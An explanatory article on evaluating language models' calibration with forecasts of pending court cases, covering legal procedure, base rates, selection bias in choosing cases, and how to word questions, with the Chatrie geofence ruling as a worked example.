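# Testing language models' calibration on pending court cases

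## What the test is and the court terms it needs

To test a language model's calibration on pending court cases, an evaluator asks the model for the probability of a particular ruling and compares its answer with what the court later does. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a system that produces text after training on a very large body of writing. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Lawsuits, appeals and regulatory proceedings suit this test because nobody knows the outcome when the question is asked, and a court or agency will usually publish it later.

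### One question, from forecast to score

In an invented case, Harlan Freight, a trucking company in Iowa, bought route-planning software from Corvid Systems, a company in Colorado. The software failed, Harlan sued in Iowa for breach of contract, and a jury awarded it $4 million. Corvid has appealed. On 1 March an evaluator asks a model, "Will the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit reverse the judgment against Corvid, in whole or in part, by 31 December?" The model answers 70%. In October the court publishes an opinion reversing the judgment, so the evaluator marks the question "yes" and scores the forecast. A common measure is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. This forecast scores 0.09, but it would have scored 0.49 if the court had left the judgment in place.

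The evaluator's query is a forecasting question, which asks about a future event and has a stated deadline and stated rules for deciding the answer. Those rules are the resolution criteria. Resolution means declaring the answer once the event has happened or the deadline has passed. The resolution source is the document that determines the answer, in this case the Eighth Circuit's published opinion. A forecast is only worth scoring if the model had no access to the result, so evaluators check the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. The training data of a model with a January cutoff cannot include a ruling from the following October.

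The evaluator can learn almost nothing about calibration from October's ruling. Reversal was the likelier result whether Corvid's true chance was 55% or 95%, and an affirmance would not have refuted the 70% forecast, since three in ten such forecasts should fail. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines calibration as a property of a population of predictions. Suppose the model gives 70% to reversal in ten unrelated appeals. If it is perfectly calibrated, the expected number of reversals is seven, but the chance of exactly seven is only about 27%, and the chance of anything from five to nine is about 92%. If the model is badly overconfident and the real chance of each reversal is 50%, seven or more reversals would still occur in about one set of ten in six. Even ten cases therefore give only weak evidence of whether the model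 is well calibrated.

Calibration is also distinct from accuracy. If courts reverse 10% of the appeals in some class, that 10% is the base rate, the frequency of an outcome among similar cases. A model that answers "10%" for every appeal in the class will be well calibrated, but its answers won't help identify which appeals will succeed. Calibration still matters to anyone who has to act on a forecast, yet developers seldom report it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. OpenAI's report on the much older GPT-4 included some calibration figures.

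### A civil case from complaint to Supreme Court

A civil case begins when the plaintiff, the party seeking relief, files a complaint that describes the alleged wrong and requests a remedy. Harlan could file in federal court because the two companies come from different states and the amount in dispute exceeds $75,000. U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, describes this as one of the routes into the federal system in its material for journalists. The defendant generally has 21 days to answer. It can instead file a motion to dismiss, arguing for example that the court lacks jurisdiction or that the complaint states no legally enforceable claim.

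To dismiss a case is to end it without a judgment for the plaintiff, but a dismissal isn't always final. The U.S. Courts' *Glossary of Legal Terms* defines a dismissal "with prejudice" as one that prevents an identical lawsuit later, and a dismissal "without prejudice" as one that allows it. If the court grants Corvid's motion in May without prejudice, Harlan might file a better complaint in June.

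If the case survives, the parties enter discovery, in which they exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. Either side may then move for summary judgment, which asks the judge to decide without a trial because no factual dispute requires one and the law clearly favours that side. The case ends if the judge grants the motion in full. If the judge grants it only in part, the remaining issues go to trial, and both sides can plausibly claim to have won.

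The parties can also settle, which means resolving the dispute by agreement, often with a payment and usually without any admission of fault. They can settle at any point, even while the jury is deliberating. The public often never learns the terms, and sometimes never learns that the parties settled. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, sampled 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 states and found that 34% ended in settlement, 22% in a win for the plaintiff and 44% in a loss for the plaintiff, including dismissals on procedural grounds.

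Few cases reach trial. In those that do, a jury of six to twelve people, or a judge alone, decides whether the plaintiff's claims are more likely true than not. The court then enters a judgment, its official decision resolving the dispute.

The loser can normally appeal, but a party that settled cannot. In the federal courts of appeals, a randomly assigned panel of three judges usually decides the case. According to the U.S. Courts guide to appellate cases, the panel works only from the record of the earlier proceedings and hears no new evidence or witnesses. Judges decide more than 80% of federal appeals on the written briefs alone, so forecasters usually have no judges' questions to interpret.

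A disposition is how a court decides a case. Title 28 of the U.S. Code lets appellate courts "affirm, modify, vacate, set aside or reverse" a judgment and remand the case. To affirm is to find the lower court's decision correct and let it stand, in which case Harlan would keep its $4 million. To reverse is to set the decision aside as wrong. To remand is to send the case back to the lower court for further proceedings. A remand often accompanies a reversal, so Corvid could win its appeal and then lose again at a second trial.

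To vacate a judgment is to cancel it, which Johnson (2026), in *A History of Vacatur*, likens to voiding a check. An appellate court reverses a judgment when it finds it wrong on the merits, but it may vacate one because of fraud, a lack of jurisdiction or some other irregularity, without deciding who should have won. Johnson's main complaint is that the Supreme Court now often vacates in ordinary disputes too. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it overturned the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges had deferred to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, and vacated two judgments that had relied on it, without holding that either lower court had reached the wrong result. If the Eighth Circuit vacated the judgment in Corvid's appeal in this way, the question of 1 March would have no obvious answer, because the judgment would be gone but the court would not have reversed it.

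A case is moot when the controversy has ended, or there never was a real one, leaving a court nothing to rule on. Johnson describes the Supreme Court's practice when a civil case becomes moot on its way there: the Court wipes out the lower court's judgment and directs that court to dismiss the case. The party that lost in the lower court then escapes the judgment without persuading the Supreme Court that it was right.

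After the panel's decision, a party can ask the same judges or the full court (sitting en banc) to rehear the case. It can also petition the Supreme Court for a writ of certiorari, an order calling up the case for review. The Court is mostly free to refuse. According to U.S. Courts' *Appeals*, the Court typically takes a case only when an unusually important legal principle is at stake or when federal appeals courts have read a law differently. The courts of appeals handle more than 50,000 cases a year, and the Supreme Court hears argument in fewer than 100. A case that the Court agrees to decide after briefing, usually with oral argument, is called a merits case. The petitioner is the party that lost below and asked for review. The Court can also grant a petition, vacate the judgment and remand the case (send it back) in a single order, usually so that the lower court can apply a new precedent.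 It disposes of many petitions this way without considering their merits.

### How regulatory proceedings differ

In a regulatory proceeding, an agency makes the first decision. A dispute may go before an administrative law judge, an agency officer who applies the laws the agency administers. Other proceedings, such as those on whether to approve a drug or adopt a rule, have no plaintiff or defendant, so a forecasting question about them has to specify an agency action rather than a winner.

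After a federal agency makes a decision, a party unhappy with it can usually petition a court of appeals directly, although some disputes, such as those over Social Security benefits, may have to start in a district court. Confusingly, lawyers call this party a petitioner too. The reviewing court relies on the agency's record and generally overturns findings of fact only if they are "clearly erroneous". One proceeding can thus produce two official answers a year or more apart, and they may conflict.

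### Prospective tests, retrospective tests and legal judgment prediction

The Harlan example is a prospective test, in which the evaluator records the forecast before the outcome exists. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call this the gold standard but concede that it can take months or years. That is too slow for a developer comparing this week's model with last week's. Most researchers therefore run retrospective tests, or backtests. They take cases that courts have already decided, limit the model to information available by a date before the decision, and score its answers immediately.

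A retrospective test depends on the model not knowing the result. Paleka and colleagues warn that a developer's stated knowledge cutoff is a guideline, not a guarantee. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) similarly notes that hiding later documents approximates what a forecaster could have known, but that knowledge stored in the model may remain. Lera and colleagues trained their forecasting model on the earliest 80% of their cases and tested it on the latest 20%. They withheld the filing that recorded each outcome, along with everything filed on or after that date. These precautions work for their forecaster, a set of decision trees with no knowledge beyond the data it is given. But a general-purpose language model is trained on much of the internet, and withholding the court's order does not help if that training data included a news story about the verdict.

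Both kinds of test differ from legal judgment prediction, an older research task with a misleading name. *MultiJustice* (2025) defines the task as predicting the outcome of a case from a description of its facts, but in practice it mostly means sorting decided cases into categories. *VERDICT* (2026), for instance, assigns each criminal case the relevant article of law, the charge and one of ten ranges of prison term. Research on the task continues. *LegalEvolver* (2026) does much the same for Chinese criminal cases, with test sets covering 201 distinct charges.

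The trouble is that researchers often take the facts from the judgment, which a court writes after deciding the case and which may contain the verdict. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, report a review by Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride, which found that only 12 of 171 papers claiming to predict court decisions did so. Medvedeva had earlier proposed, with Martijn Wieling and Michel Vols in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2023), separating forecasting from two easier tasks: identifying an outcome in a judgment's text and categorising judgments by outcome. Some studies do make real forecasts, such as *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, in which Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues worked on applications still awaiting a decision at the European Court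 of Human Rights. But a high score on the usual task is poor evidence that a system can forecast, and no evidence that it is calibrated. *VERDICT* uses five measures, all of which count correct labels, so a hesitant right answer scores the same as a confident one.

### Why evaluators want pending cases

A model can't have memorised the outcome of a pending appeal, because the court hasn't decided it yet. Memorisation is the main worry with ordinary benchmarks, whose answers can end up in a model's training data. Kapoor and colleagues cite a check in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy pre-2021 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of ten recent easy ones.

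Many forecasting questions about politics or business share that advantage, but people may dispute what happened. In a court case, an official body with no stake in the test gives the answer in writing on a known date. The evidence is also unusually open. Nearly all filings in federal civil cases are available through PACER, the courts' online records system, and each case has a docket, a dated log of everything that has happened in it. An evaluator can therefore reconstruct fairly exactly what a forecaster could have read on a given date. Some material remains unavailable, including sealed documents, settlement talks and most of what the parties obtain in discovery.

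Pending cases are difficult to use as test questions for three reasons. Many never reach a ruling, because the parties settle or the plaintiff drops the case. When a court does rule, it often leaves the evaluator's question unanswered, as a bare order to vacate would in Corvid's appeal. And once a ruling is published, the question is no longer a reliable test of later models, because their training data may include the ruling.

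## Choosing proceedings that will end in a usable outcome

Most lawsuits make poor test questions because they end before anyone decides who was right. Of the 407,379 civil cases that ended in the federal trial courts in the year to September 2025, only 0.4% reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *Table C-4*. An evaluator who used new lawsuits and asked which side would win at trial would wait years and then discard nearly every question. Appeals, Supreme Court petitions and agency proceedings end in a ruling far more often, but some of these are scarce and others nearly always have the same outcome.

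The table below compares five American sources of cases. The counts of Supreme Court cases come from the Court's *2025 Year End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2025) and cover the 2024 Term, which began in October 2024. Two unofficial sources provide other figures for the Court, covering different periods. SCOTUSGate, a dashboard of the Court's docket during a later term, shows how often and how quickly the Court accepts petitions, and Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, gives the petitioners' historical success rate. The other rows use official figures for the year to September 2025, from U.S. Courts' *Table B-5* for the outcomes of appeals, *Table B-4* and *Table B-4C* for their duration, and *Table T-3* for the wait before a jury trial.

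| Source of cases | Number a year | Time to a decision | Share ending in a ruling | Documents available | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court merits cases | 73 argued | Nearly always by early July of the same term | About 93% | Briefs, opinions below, argument transcript | Petitioner wins 66% or more |
| Petitions for Supreme Court review | 3,856 filed | 135 days on average, for those granted | Nearly all | Petition, any response, opinions below | 4.3% granted if the fee is paid, 0.3% if the Court waives it |
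| Federal appeals, all types | 40,411 ended | Median 9.9 months | 60% | Briefs, trial record, judgment below | 7.9% reversed |
| Federal appeals from agency decisions | 4,427 ended | Median 13.7 months | 55% | Briefs, agency record | 6.2% reversed |
| Federal civil jury trials | 1,182 | Median 37.0 months from filing to the start of trial | 0.3% of civil cases get this far | Pleadings, motions, pretrial orders | Not in these tables |

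### Courts that choose their own cases

Supreme Court merits cases are the most convenient. The Court issued final decisions in 68 of the 73 it heard in its 2024 Term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026). It occasionally postpones a decision, as in *Louisiana v. Callais*, a redistricting dispute that it heard again in the following term before deciding. Arguments run from October to April, so a question asked on the day of argument usually has an answer within nine months.

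Forecasters can read a great deal about these cases and still be surprised by the outcome. Feldman recalls *Chatrie v. United States*, about warrants that let police find out whose phones were near a crime. After the argument, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to permit such warrants. The justices then ruled 6–3 that collecting Chatrie's location records was a search.

The drawback is the small number of cases. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives the petitioner a 70% chance of winning in each of 60 cases, about a term's worth. By chance, the share of petitioners who win could fall anywhere from about 58% to 82%. An evaluator can detect severe miscalibration from one term's cases but would need several terms to detect a moderate error, and by then the developer will have replaced the model.

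Petitions for Supreme Court review are plentiful, but almost all of them fail. A model that answers "4%" for every paid petition will get a Brier score of about 0.04, which looks very good but requires no legal knowledge beyond the fact that the Court usually refuses. Petitions are still useful for testing very low probabilities. The Court received 1,329 paid petitions in the 2024 Term. At a grant rate of 4.3%, it would accept about 57 of them, so a model that gave each one a 1% chance, which implies about 13 grants, would be clearly wrong.

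A court that chooses its cases tends to choose those in which it doubts the decision below. Feldman mentions a theory that the justices have more to gain by overturning a lower court than by upholding it. State high courts can show the same pattern. The Texas Supreme Court reversed in 72.3% of the cases it heard and decided in its 2024–2025 term, according to The Texas Lawbook. A base rate from one of these courts is therefore useless for predicting an ordinary appeal, which the losing party has a right to bring and usually loses.

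### Ordinary federal appeals

The federal courts of appeals decided 24,318 appeals on the merits in the year to September 2025, about 60% of all appeals that ended in that period. Most of the rest ended on procedural grounds. Reversal rates were 11.5% in civil cases between private parties, 7.5% in criminal cases and 4.3% in bankruptcy cases.

Corvid's appeal, the invented example from the previous section, shows how easily an evaluator can pick the wrong base rate. In the Eighth Circuit, 543 private civil appeals ended that year, excluding prisoners' petitions and bankruptcies. The court decided 355 of them on the merits and reversed in 47, which gives the official reversal rate of 13.2%. The question of 1 March, however, resolves "no" if the appeal ends without a decision, so the relevant figure is closer to 47 out of 543, or 8.7%. But 8.7% is too low because U.S. Courts counts a judgment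 affirmed in part and reversed in part as affirmed, while the question counts it as "yes". The official table doesn't show how much higher the true base rate is. Whatever the exact rate, the model's 70% forecast needs strong support from the facts of the case.

A single event can also distort a year's figures. The District of Columbia Circuit reversed in 153 of its 176 criminal appeals, or 86.9%, probably because of the January 2025 mass pardon of people prosecuted over the attack on the Capitol, many of whom had appeals pending there. Excluding that court lowers the national reversal rate in criminal appeals from 7.5% to 5.4%. Evaluators should compare a base rate from the latest table with earlier years before using it.

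The median appeal decided on the merits took 4.6 months in the Eighth Circuit and 11.9 in the Ninth. After oral argument, the national median wait is only 3.2 months. Judges decide most appeals without argument, but U.S. Courts' *Table B-10* shows 5,798 argued cases for the year. Argued appeals are probably the best compromise among American cases for a prospective test. They are about a hundred times as numerous as Supreme Court decisions, most are decided within a few months of argument, and settlement is less likely so late in a case.

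Nearly all of these appeals also end with a written explanation. Judges disposed of fewer than 5% of them without giving reasons. U.S. Courts' *Table B-12* classifies 85.9% of the final opinions and orders as "unpublished", which mainly means that they do not bind later courts. The public can usually still read them.

These tables omit the Federal Circuit, a specialised court that hears patent appeals from all over the country. Sterne Kessler, a law firm that tracks the Federal Circuit, found that the court affirmed in 70% of appeals from the patent office, the district courts and the International Trade Commission in 2025. It vacated and remanded in 16% and reversed in 9%. A question about reversal alone would miss the more common way for an appellant to win.

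### Motions and jury trials

Trial courts offer far more material, mostly rulings on motions. About 78% of the federal civil cases that ended in the year to September 2025 ended after some court action but before a pretrial conference. Judges rule on motions to dismiss and many motions for summary judgment at that stage. Both sides file briefs, the docket records the result, and the ruling can come long before the case ends.

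The drawback of using rulings on motions is that no base rate is readily available. The judiciary's tables on civil cases count cases by the stage at which they ended and don't show how many motions judges granted. An evaluator therefore has to collect past rulings from dockets and classify them, including the many that grant a motion only in part.

Jury trials are the least practical source. There were only 1,182 in federal civil cases that year, and the median wait from filing to the start of a jury trial was 37 months, which leaves the parties plenty of time to settle. Trials took place in 6.2% of patent suits over generic drugs, compared with 0.1% of the personal injury suits that reach federal court because the parties come from different states. Mass litigation over a few products can dominate the totals. One category of those injury suits made up 162,125 of the 407,379 cases, but leaving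 it out raises the overall trial rate only to 0.6%.

### Agencies, and courts outside the United States

Some agency decisions follow a set timetable, which is an advantage over litigation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to act on a standard application for a new drug within ten months and on a priority application within six, in many cases counting from the end of a 60-day initial check. The patent office's appeal board, which hears challenges to existing patents, generally has to rule within a year of opening a review, with a possible six-month extension. An evaluator can therefore set a deadline by which most of the questions will resolve. Companies can still withdraw a drug application before a decision, and the parties to a patent challenge can settle.

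Merger reviews are harder to use. Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, or longer if the reviewing agency demands more information. They can go ahead if the agency takes no action, which is the most common outcome. Because the agency may never formally approve a deal, a question about whether it will sue to block the deal by a given date has a clearer answer than one about whether it will approve the deal. Rulemaking is even slower. An agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and may then issue a final rule, change the proposal or take no further action for years. Congress sometimes sets a deadline, but agencies often miss it.

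The base rate for each of these proceedings should come from the agency concerned and use that agency's own definitions. The judiciary's figures cover only the later stage, when someone takes the agency to court, and their averages can also mislead. Of the 2,454 agency appeals decided on the merits, 1,256 were in the Ninth Circuit, which has a large immigration docket and reversed in 4.3%. The District of Columbia Circuit, where many challenges to national regulations end up, reversed in 13 of 86, or 15.1%. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 24%, but even the low end is above the national figure of 6.2%, which would be a poor starting point for a case about a new regulation. These cases are also slow, with a median of 17.1 months in that court.

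Outcome labels vary from court to court. The Ninth Circuit recorded 92% of its agency appeals as affirmed or enforced, while the Sixth Circuit recorded only 7% that way. The Sixth Circuit reversed in only 5 of 111 cases, so it is not especially hostile to agencies. It recorded 77 of the rest as "other", probably because its clerks use that label for petitions the court denies.

Outside the United States, a larger share of lawsuits may end in a ruling. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, put the American settlement rate at around two-thirds and say that it is often 20% or lower elsewhere. An evaluator who used German or Japanese cases might lose fewer of them to settlement, though the 20% figure covers many countries and the rate in any one court could be very different. But many foreign courts publish their judgments and not the parties' filings, so a forecaster has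 less to work from. International courts can also supply cases, as Medvedeva and Üstun's forecasts for the European Court of Human Rights show.

### How predictable ordinary lawsuits are

An evaluator who does use ordinary lawsuits can look to Lera and colleagues for the best evidence so far of how predictable their outcomes are. Their dataset covers 102,721 civil cases filed between 1996 and 2022, with 835,190 filings and court orders. At each filing, their system estimates the probability that the plaintiff will win, lose, or settle.

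A language model read each document and answered a fixed set of questions about it, such as who the parties were, what they wanted and whether a motion was pending. It also wrote a summary of at most 500 characters and identified how the case ended. The forecasts came from gradient-boosted decision trees, not the language model. This standard statistical method adds up hundreds of small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. The trees used 98 features of each document, and the most informative were the plaintiffs' win rates in earlier cases with similar text. The results therefore show what forecasts the court record can support, but not whether a language model's own probabilities are calibrated.

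In the test set, the latest 20,545 cases, the outcome predicted as most probable was correct for 61% of documents. Always answering "settlement", the most common outcome, would have been correct for 45%. Simple information about the court, the parties and the stage of the case was enough to reach 58%, most of that gain. When the researchers trained the trees on cases from some states and tested them on cases from others, accuracy fell to 54%.

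The trees' confident forecasts were much more accurate. When the trees gave a plaintiff more than a 90% chance of winning, they were right 97% of the time, and when they gave more than a 90% chance of losing, they were right 95% of the time. That is about what good calibration requires. However, such forecasts covered only about one document in twenty, and the paper reports accuracy instead of the Brier score that a test of calibration would give. It also counts each document separately, and the average test case has seven, so long cases carry more weight and one unusual lawsuit can produce many errors.

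Lera and colleagues found that forecasts did not, on average, become more certain as a case went on and its file grew. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when one outcome is certain and about 1.10 when all three are equally likely. Average entropy rose from 0.77 for the earliest documents to 0.88 for the latest, because the easy cases had dropped out. Among cases of the same final length, it stayed between 0.82 and 0.84 throughout. An evaluator therefore gains little by waiting for more filings before asking about the final outcome. Choosing cases by subject has more effect. Tort cases, which concern injuries and other civil wrongs, were the most predictable, and disputes over property, intellectual property and business were the least.

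Private settlements are a serious problem for recording outcomes, because the docket often shows only that the plaintiff dropped the case. Lera and colleagues counted such cases as losses. They found settlements in 34% of cases, while an earlier study of two federal districts, by Theodore Eisenberg and Charlotte Lanvers, estimated about two-thirds. If the higher figure held for the whole sample, most of the cases counted as losses would be settlements. It probably does not, since state courts handle many routine claims that nobody contests. Still, some confident forecasts of a loss may have been scored as correct when the plaintiff was paid to drop the case.

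### Why tried cases are unusual

The cases that reach trial are not a random sample of those that began. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) gives the classic explanation. Suppose Harlan is suing for $100,000. Each side would spend $15,000 on a trial but $5,000 on reaching a settlement, so they would save a total of $20,000 by settling.

Harlan thinks it has a 70% chance of winning. It expects a trial to bring in $70,000 on average and cost an extra $10,000, so it will accept any settlement above $60,000. If Corvid puts Harlan's chance at 60%, it expects to lose $60,000 at trial and spend an extra $10,000, so it will pay up to $70,000. They settle, because any figure between $60,000 and $70,000 suits both sides. If Corvid puts Harlan's chance at only 40%, it will pay no more than $50,000, which is less than Harlan will accept, so they go to trial.

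In general, the parties go to trial when the plaintiff's estimate of its own chance of winning exceeds the defendant's estimate of that chance by more than (*C* − *S*) / *J*, where *C* is the two sides' total cost of a trial, *S* their total cost of settling, and *J* the amount at stake. In this example the threshold is 20,000 / 100,000, or 0.20. The parties could disagree and still settle easily if Corvid were the more pessimistic of the two.

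Gaps that wide are most likely in close cases. In Priest and Klein's model, each case has a position on a line, the legal standard is a point on that line, and each party estimates the case's position with some error. In Klerman and Lee's first example, the plaintiff thinks its case sits exactly on the standard, so it puts its chance of winning at 50%. The defendant's estimate is one standard deviation less favourable to the plaintiff, so it puts that chance at 16%. The gap is 34 percentage points, so with a threshold of 20 the case goes to trial. In their second example, the plaintiff's estimate is two standard deviations below the standard and the defendant's is again one lower, so they put the plaintiff's chance at 2.2% and 0.1%. The parties disagree just as much about the facts, but they settle because both can see that the plaintiff's case is hopeless.

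From this, Priest and Klein drew the bolder conclusion that plaintiffs will tend to win about half of the cases that reach trial. This is a prediction about the average across trials, but people still overstate it. For example, *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a prediction that every case making it into court has a 50% chance of winning. Even the average approaches exactly half only as the parties' estimates approach perfect accuracy, at which point no cases would go to trial, and only if both parties have the same amount at stake. Priest and Klein thought real litigation was close to this limit because only about 1% of American cases reached trial, and they assumed the other 99% settled. Later research showed that judges end many of those cases by ruling on motions.

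Other theories of bargaining give different win rates. If one side knows more than the other, as a doctor may in a malpractice suit, the better-informed side tends to win more of the trials, and Steven Shavell proved that any rate of plaintiff victory is possible. The parties may also fail to agree even when some settlement would suit both. The basic claim that close cases are more likely to go to trial has held up much better. *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, by Klerman, Lee and Liu, finds that it holds in most versions of a model in which neither side is fully informed.

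Direct evidence shows selection too, though not always towards close cases. Klerman and Lee describe a study in which David Studdert and Michelle Mello asked experts to review malpractice claims, including ones that had settled. Claims that involved a medical error went to trial 10% of the time, against 23% for the others, so the stronger claims were more likely to settle. A study of New York injury cases found little or no selection by value. Since an evaluator can't assume that selection runs in a particular direction, it is safest to apply a model's record on tried cases only to tried cases, and not to use a win rate from trials as the base rate for newly filed suits.

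### Cases that outlast the deadline

Ending a test before every case is decided can create another selection problem if only the finished cases are scored. Suppose an evaluator enrols 100 lawsuits, all of which will eventually end in a judgment, and asks a model for the probability that the plaintiff will win each one. After a year, 40 have ended, with 10 wins for plaintiffs. The other 60 end later, with 30 wins. The win rate across all 100 cases is 40%, but an evaluator who scores only those finished in the first year will see 25%.

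This is enough to make the worse forecaster look better. A model that gave every plaintiff a 40% chance of winning would be perfectly calibrated over the 100 cases, and its Brier score on the first 40 would be 0.21. A model that gave every plaintiff a 25% chance would have a lower, and so better, score of 0.19 on those 40. Over all 100 cases, however, the calibrated model would score 0.24 and the other 0.26.

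The median civil case takes 15.6 months from filing to end, according to U.S. Courts' *Table C-5*, so a one-year test of new lawsuits would miss the outcomes of more than half. The median was 5.1 months for cases that ended without any court action and 30.7 months for those that ended at trial. The cases that finished early would mostly be ones that nobody fought very hard. Lera and colleagues found that longer cases are harder to predict from the outset, so the early results would probably overstate a forecaster's accuracy. Their own test may have the same bias, because they left out pending cases and their test set was made up of the newest cases, which had had the least time to finish.

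Sampling from the cases pending on a given day creates the opposite bias, because slow cases stay on the docket longer and are overrepresented. On 30 September 2025, 26.2% of the civil cases pending in the Southern District of New York were at least three years old, compared with 6.3% in Connecticut, according to U.S. Courts' *Table C-6*. The cases that end in a given year also differ from those that begin in it. U.S. Courts' *Table C* shows 303,563 new civil cases in the federal trial courts and 407,539 that ended, as the courts worked through a backlog.

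### Enrolling cases without these biases

The best protection is to write down a rule before the test and enrol every case that meets it on a set date. The rule should refer to an event, such as "every private civil appeal argued in the Eighth Circuit during March", so that it includes both fast and slow cases and the evaluator can't pick the interesting ones. Each case stays in the test until it ends. If the evaluator has to publish early, the results should include the number of open cases and the forecasts for them, so that readers can judge how much the late rulings might change the score.

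An evaluator can also keep a deadline and make it part of the question. In the example of 100 lawsuits, the answer to "Will the plaintiff win within a year?" is "yes" in 10 cases and "no" in 90, and no case drops out. But the forecast then depends on timing as well as the merits, so a low probability could reflect a weak claim or an expected delay.

Settlement should be one of the possible outcomes wherever the parties can still settle. The model then gives three probabilities that add up to 100%, as Lera and colleagues' trees did. An evaluator who asks only whether the plaintiff or the defendant will win has to discard every case that settles, and those are the cases in which the parties came closest to agreeing. The docket may show a private settlement only as a dismissal, so the evaluator needs to state in the resolution criteria, in advance, how such a dismissal counts.

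The last remedy is to ask about the next ruling instead of the final result. In Harlan's suit, an evaluator could ask in April whether the judge will grant Corvid's motion to dismiss, and later whether the judge will grant summary judgment. Each question can have an answer within months, even if the parties settle before trial. One lawsuit can supply several questions this way, but their answers are not independent, because a judge who thinks Harlan's claim is weak in May may well still think so the following year. Twenty questions from five lawsuits therefore provide weaker evidence of calibration than one question from each of twenty lawsuits.

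## Writing a question that the ruling will settle

Courts decide the issues the parties raise, sometimes only some of them, and have their own terms for the result. A forecasting question that ignores this may have no clear answer, or one that depends on who reads the ruling. In June 2026, for example, three AI products predicted the outcome of *Chatrie v. United States*, the Supreme Court case about warrants for phone location data, and whether they were right depends on the meaning of "reverse".

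### The Chatrie test

In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia. The police obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to search its records for phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users, then more data on nine whom the police selected, and finally the identities of three, including Okello Chatrie.

Chatrie argued that the police had conducted a search under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, and that the warrant was invalid. He asked the trial court to suppress (exclude) the evidence. The judge agreed that the warrant was unconstitutional but refused, because the officers had relied on it in good faith. The full Fourth Circuit affirmed in a single sentence, with its judges split 7–7 on whether there had been a search.

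The National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) describes a test of three products for lawyers (CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé) on a case argued before the Supreme Court in April 2026. The testers gave each product the petition, each side's main brief, a volume of the case record and the transcript of the argument. They ran the same prompt once on each product and published the results on 17 June, while the case was still pending.

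All three products predicted that the Court would reverse, two of them by 5–4 and the other by 7–2. The prediction was not obvious, since 14 of the 15 Fourth Circuit judges had voted to affirm. On 29 June the Court ruled in Chatrie's favour, 6–3. Each product was wrong about only one of the nine justices. The two that predicted 5–4 expected Justice Kavanaugh to dissent, and the third expected Justice Barrett to join the majority.

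In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the police had conducted a search and left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant made that search reasonable. It therefore vacated the judgment and remanded the case instead of reversing. The products could have predicted this, because the prompt allowed them to choose "other disposition" as well as "affirm" and "reverse" for each justice's vote.

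The prompt also asked for confidence as high, medium or low. An evaluator needs a numerical probability to calculate a Brier score, so the test could not have measured calibration even with hundreds of cases.

### Four questions about one ruling

Suppose an evaluator had asked four yes-or-no questions about *Chatrie* in May 2026.

| Question | What the Court did | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will the Supreme Court reverse the Fourth Circuit's judgment? | Vacated it and remanded the case | "No" if read literally, "yes" if "reverse" includes "vacate" |
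| Will the Supreme Court hold that the police conducted a search? | Held that they did | "Yes" |
| Will the Supreme Court hold that the warrant was unconstitutional? | Left this to the Fourth Circuit | "No", although it didn't uphold the warrant either |
| Will the evidence against Chatrie be suppressed? | Did not consider this | None yet, unless the question has a deadline |

A model that gave an 80% chance of reversal would get a Brier score of 0.04 if the evaluator counted the ruling as a reversal and 0.64 if not. An evaluator who makes that choice after seeing the forecasts can therefore make the model look good or bad. The three products deserve credit for predicting that the judgment would not stand, but they would not deserve it on a question that distinguished reversing from vacating.

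The question about a search has the clearest answer because it closely follows the legal issue the Court had agreed to decide. Questions about the votes would need more care. The vote was 6–3, but only five justices joined the majority opinion. Justice Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but did not join, reasoning instead that the data was Chatrie's property. Only two of the three dissenters endorsed the argument that there had been no search. Justice Thomas joined only the part of the dissent that said the Court should not have taken the case, or should have affirmed because of the officers' good faith.

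On the warrant, "no" could mean either that the Court upheld it or, as happened, that the Court declined to decide, which are very different results. Justices Jackson and Sotomayor would have gone further and found the search unconstitutional. According to the National Law Review, the products' answers pointed to a ruling that would require more judicial oversight of the later stages of a geofence search. The answers were right about which side would win but overestimated how much the Court would decide.

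The question about suppression was poor from the start. The Court had agreed to consider only whether the police violated the Fourth Amendment and had declined to consider whether to exclude the evidence, so a forecaster who read the order granting review would have known that it was very unlikely to suppress anything that summer. If the question covers any court and has no deadline, it remains open. In October the Fourth Circuit scheduled a new argument (Mealey's, *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case*, 2026). The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says the good-faith exception will "almost certainly" apply. If it does, Chatrie will gain nothing from his win in the Supreme Court.

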